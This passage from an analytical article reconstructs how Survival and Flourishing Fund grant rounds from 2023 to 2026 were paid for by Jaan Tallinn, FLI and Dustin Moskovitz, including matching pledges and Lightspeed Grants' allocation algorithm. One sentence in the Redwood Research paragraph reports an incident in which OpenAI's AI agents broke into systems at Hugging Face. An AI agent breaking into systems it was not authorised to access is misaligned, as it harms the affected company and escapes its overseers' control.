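Some of these grants are less generous than they look because they include matching pledges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that $719,000 of FAR AI's $919,000 in 2025 was a pledge of 25 cents for each dollar from other donors. FAR AI had to raise almost $2.9 million elsewhere to collect the full pledge. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, had to raise $994,000 to collect nearly all of its grant. Of METR's $2,201,000 in 2026, $1,426,000 was a matching pledge.

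The increases in 2026 also owe a lot to a new donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a Funder that year. If the amounts in SFF's list are in the same order as the two donors' names, Moskovitz accounted for $3,011,000 of Lightcone's total, $771,000 of FAR AI's and $562,000 of ALLFED's. Without his money, FAR AI and ALLFED would each have been offered little more than $100,000.

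Redwood Research no longer appears on SFF's list, but it is still active in the field. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported for The Next Web that Redwood was funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a much larger grant-maker that Moskovitz helped to found. A lack of support from other donors therefore does not explain its absence from the list. Redwood had also investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

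The Center for AI Safety got $22,000 in the first half of 2023 and a recommendation of $909,000 in the second half, more than 40 times as much, so a small grant that year was not a sign of lasting disfavour.

The round had 29 recipients, counting FAR AI once, and 13 of them received grants again in SFF's 2025 or 2026 rounds. Twelve of the 13 worked at least partly on AI. The other was ALLFED, one of the round's ten recipients outside AI. Three more of those ten, Basis, the Charter Cities Institute and the Norwegian centre, received further grants in 2024 but not in 2025 or 2026.

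This fits SFF's move towards AI, but the list contains only successful applications. A missing organisation could have applied and been rejected, found other donors or stopped applying. Some organisations also changed form, as when Ought moved Elicit into a separate company in September 2023, five months after SFF recommended its grant.

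## Who paid, and the round's place in Tallinn's 2023 giving

The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn and FLI as Funders on its page for SFF-2023-H1 but did not say how much each paid. In its running list of grants, it credited every grant in the round to Tallinn alone.

Vipul Naik, who keeps a public database of donations, commented under Austin's post on 27 November 2023 that he could probably work out the split by comparing SFF's table with the grants that FLI and Tallinn had each published. He wondered why SFF had left the split out.

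FLI appears to have paid $5 million, which leaves about $15.5 million for Tallinn. SFF has published no split for this round, so both figures are inferred from matching amounts, but FLI's list alone is enough to make them fairly firm.

### Matching the amounts

The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* lists 16 grants. Seven of them fit rows in SFF's table.

| Recipient | SFF's recommendation | FLI's grant | Remainder |
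|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI (main grant) | $2,028,000 | $1,858,000 | $170,000 |
| Alignment Research Center (Evals team) | $3,247,000 | $1,401,000 | $1,846,000 |
| Redwood Research | $1,098,000 | $500,000 | $598,000 |
| BERI-CHAI | $631,000 | $481,000 | $150,000 |
| University of Chicago | $380,000 | $380,000 | $0 |
| Ought | $358,000 | $358,000 | $0 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | $22,000 | $0 |
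| Total | $7,764,000 | $5,000,000 | $2,764,000 |

For Chicago, Ought and the Center for AI Safety, FLI's grant equals the whole recommendation. For FAR AI and BERI-CHAI, it equals the recommendation minus the Speculation Grant that SFF had already awarded, and Tallinn pays for Speculation Grants. All five amounts match to the nearest thousand dollars, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The other two grants, to the Evals team and Redwood, are less certain because they cover only part of what SFF recommended. But FLI gave its $1,401,000 specifically to the Evals team, and the seven grants add up to exactly $5 million. The other six total $3,599,000, so the Evals grant looks like the remainder of a $5 million budget. If neither the Evals nor the Redwood grant belonged to the round, FLI's share would fall to $3.1 million and Tallinn's would rise to $17.4 million.

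The dates fit too. The Future of Life Institute's *FAR AI, Inc* (2023) and its pages for several of the other grants went online on 6 July, about two months after SFF's recommendations.

SFF did publish a separate column for FLI in its next round, which allows a check on the method. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) credited FLI with $769,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $365,000 for The Future Society, $252,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab and $162,000 for AI Impacts. All four amounts match FLI's annual report exactly.

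Three other FLI grants resemble rows in the first-half table but probably don't belong to the round:

- FLI gave the AI Objectives Institute $500,000 for two named projects. SFF had recommended only $492,000, so FLI's grant cannot be a share of it.
- FLI gave the University of California, Berkeley $600,000 for its AI Policy Hub, which trains graduate students. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity helps to run the hub and was also the partner in one of BERI's two grants. But that grant was smaller, at $522,000, and went to BERI instead of the university.
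- FLI gave the Collective Intelligence Project $150,000, exactly half of SFF's $300,000. This is the hardest of the three to rule out. FLI's money was for a single project, though, while SFF recommended general support, and including it would spoil the round total of $5 million.

Counting the last grant would move only $150,000 from Tallinn's total to FLI's. The error could be larger if FLI made a payment it did not list. FLI's *2023 Grants* covers only "some" of its institutional grants that year, and the 16 in its annual report add up to $8.6 million of the $9.9 million it spent on grantmaking. Some of the difference presumably went to FLI's fellowships and its research programme on nuclear war.

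### What each Funder paid for

On this reconstruction, FLI provided 24% of the recommended money. Of its share, 92% went to organisations that work directly on AI safety or governance, and the rest went to the Chicago laboratory, which covers AI among other risks. About 55% of Tallinn's share went to direct work on AI. He also funded all the recipients whose work had little to do with AI, including Manifold Markets, ALLFED and the Church Lab.

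FLI did not necessarily think less of those projects. The two Funders drew on the same assessments, and FLI's money for FAR AI left Tallinn with more to spend elsewhere. They may have divided the list for convenience.

The split also helps explain why the round was twice as large as SFF expected. Tallinn was the only Funder of the previous round, which came to $10 million. In this round he gave about $5.5 million more and FLI, a new Funder, added $5 million, so FLI accounts for only about half of the increase. Even without FLI, the round would have been about 50% larger than SFF's $10 million estimate.

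FLI did not raise its $5 million from the public in 2023. It reports that it took in about $625,000 that year, spent $16.3 million, and covered the difference from its endowment. Part of that endowment came from a very large gift in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Tallinn also held most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, so both Funders could afford to give this much largely because crypto prices had risen.

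Tallinn sat on FLI's five-member board in 2023, so he may have had some influence over its $5 million. But the money was FLI's, so counting it as his would overstate his giving.

### Tallinn's $44 million

In his overview of 2023, published on 20 May 2024, Tallinn reported $44 million in "endpoint grants", his term for money that reaches the organisation doing the work rather than an intermediary that passes it on. This included $0.8 million for software development and administration, leaving $43.2 million in grants. His pledge had required $23.8 million.

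He therefore gave nearly twice what he had promised. The first-half round by itself covered about 65% of the commitment.

Tallinn's $15.5 million was about 35% of the $44 million, assuming he counted all of it towards 2023. SFF planned to pay out the money by the end of May, so most of it probably reached the recipients that year. Any late payments would probably still count towards 2023. When Tallinn gave a figure for his grants in early 2025, he left out "2024 grants that were slow to disburse", which implies that he assigns late payments to the year of the original decision.

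### Lightspeed Grants and the second half of 2023

SFF expected the second-half round to distribute about the same amount, $21.29 million, but its own panel recommended only $9.16 million of that. Another $9.62 million came from Lightspeed Grants, and Tallinn had already given the remaining $2.51 million to some applicants beyond what the panel recommended.

Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the largest recipients of the first-half round, ran Lightspeed. Individuals and charities could apply for $5,000 to $5 million. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Habryka (2023) promised an application that would take one or two hours and an answer within 60 days, or 14 for urgent requests. He complained that existing grant-makers often took months, that donors waited to see whether someone else would pay first, and that organisations could not plan in the meantime.

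Habryka described Lightspeed as a kind of spinoff of SFF that would create some competition for Tallinn's money. Lightspeed had about five evaluators of its own and borrowed SFF's Speculation Grantors for urgent requests. The evaluators drew curves much as SFF's Recommenders did, but instead of having them take turns, the algorithm worked out what each would fund alone, then refunded them where their choices overlapped. If four evaluators each gave an organisation $1,000, the organisation kept $1,000 and each evaluator got $750 back to spend elsewhere. The algorithm repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund.

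Evaluators who like the same organisation thus share its cost equally, whereas in SFF's process the split depends partly on who goes first. An evaluator can still save money by hiding an interest. If one of the four pretended not to care, the other three would pay about $333 each and the fourth would pay nothing.

Lightspeed had announced a budget of $5 million but recommended nearly twice that. It made more than 90 grants, which averaged about $100,000. That was roughly a seventh of the average in SFF's first-half round. Many went to individual researchers, whom the first-half round had not served.

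The two programmes ran at the same time with similar applicants. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and SFF took them into account to avoid accidentally overfunding anyone. This may be one reason SFF's recommendations were near the bottom of its $9–21 million estimate, although SFF did not give a reason.

Tallinn also went beyond the panel's advice. Before the round ended, he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for which the panel later recommended $223,000. Tegmark is also the president of FLI.

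### Why the rounds don't add up to $44 million

SFF's two totals for 2023 add up to about $42 million, close to the $44 million Tallinn gave that year. But FLI paid part of both totals, so the rounds made up less of Tallinn's giving than these figures suggest.

| $ million | First half | Second half | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned payout | 20.74 | 21.29 | 42.03 |
| FLI's share | 5.00 | 1.55 | 6.55 |
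| Tallinn's share | 15.74 | 19.74 | 35.48 |

Tallinn's share of the first half here is slightly higher than $15.5 million because it includes GovAI's early grant in full. On these figures, the two rounds, including Lightspeed, made up about 82% of the $43.2 million he gave in grants. He must have given the other $7.7 million or so outside these rounds.

Gifts that Tallinn made outside SFF are the most obvious explanation for the difference. He could also have counted a few grants from the late 2022 round towards 2023. SFF's table might also omit any applicants that received a Speculation Grant in early 2023 but nothing from the panel.

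Other differences work in the opposite direction. Some recommended grants may have fallen through. The second-half table also includes about $762,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund, which passes money on and so is not an endpoint in Tallinn's sense. He might have counted the fund's own grants instead, possibly in a later year. All of these effects change the $7.7 million gap, so his gifts outside SFF could have been larger or smaller than that.

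### Larger rounds since 2023

Tallinn reported $51 million in endpoint grants for 2024, the last year of his pledge. He listed another $2 million separately for administration and software. The comparable 2023 figure is $43.2 million, so endpoint grants rose by about 18%.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s rounds accounted for less of Tallinn's giving in 2023. SFF expected to distribute $19.86 million through its main round and $4.1 million through a special round for technology that could be built into AI chips to verify how people use them. Even if Tallinn paid for all of it, that was less than half of the $51 million he gave that year. SFF also set up an Initiative Committee in 2023, which chooses projects itself without requiring applications.

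Each round since then has gone over the top of SFF's estimate.

| Round | SFF's estimate ($ million) | Expected payout ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 main round | 5–15 | 19.86 |
| 2024 chip round | 1–4 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 |
| 2026 Main Round | 14–28 | 63.64 |

Tallinn was again the only Funder in 2025. Early that year he pledged at least $10 million to the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million, of which $9.71 million was matching pledges. The unconditional part, about $24.6 million, was much closer to the size of the first-half round of 2023. Tallinn said he made the pledges because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested".

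The 2026 Main Round was about three times as large as SFF-2023-H1, and a second Funder again joined after applications had opened. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited applications, it named only Tallinn as a Funder and estimated $20–40 million for the main round and the three themed rounds combined. It later announced that the main round alone had totaled $63.64 million, with Dustin Moskovitz as the other Funder.

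This time SFF published separate amounts for the two donors. If the amounts are listed in the same order as the names, Tallinn's total about $34 million, including $9 million in matching pledges, and Moskovitz's total about $29 million. If so, Tallinn's part was almost as large as the whole 2025 round, and nearly all of the growth since then came from Moskovitz.
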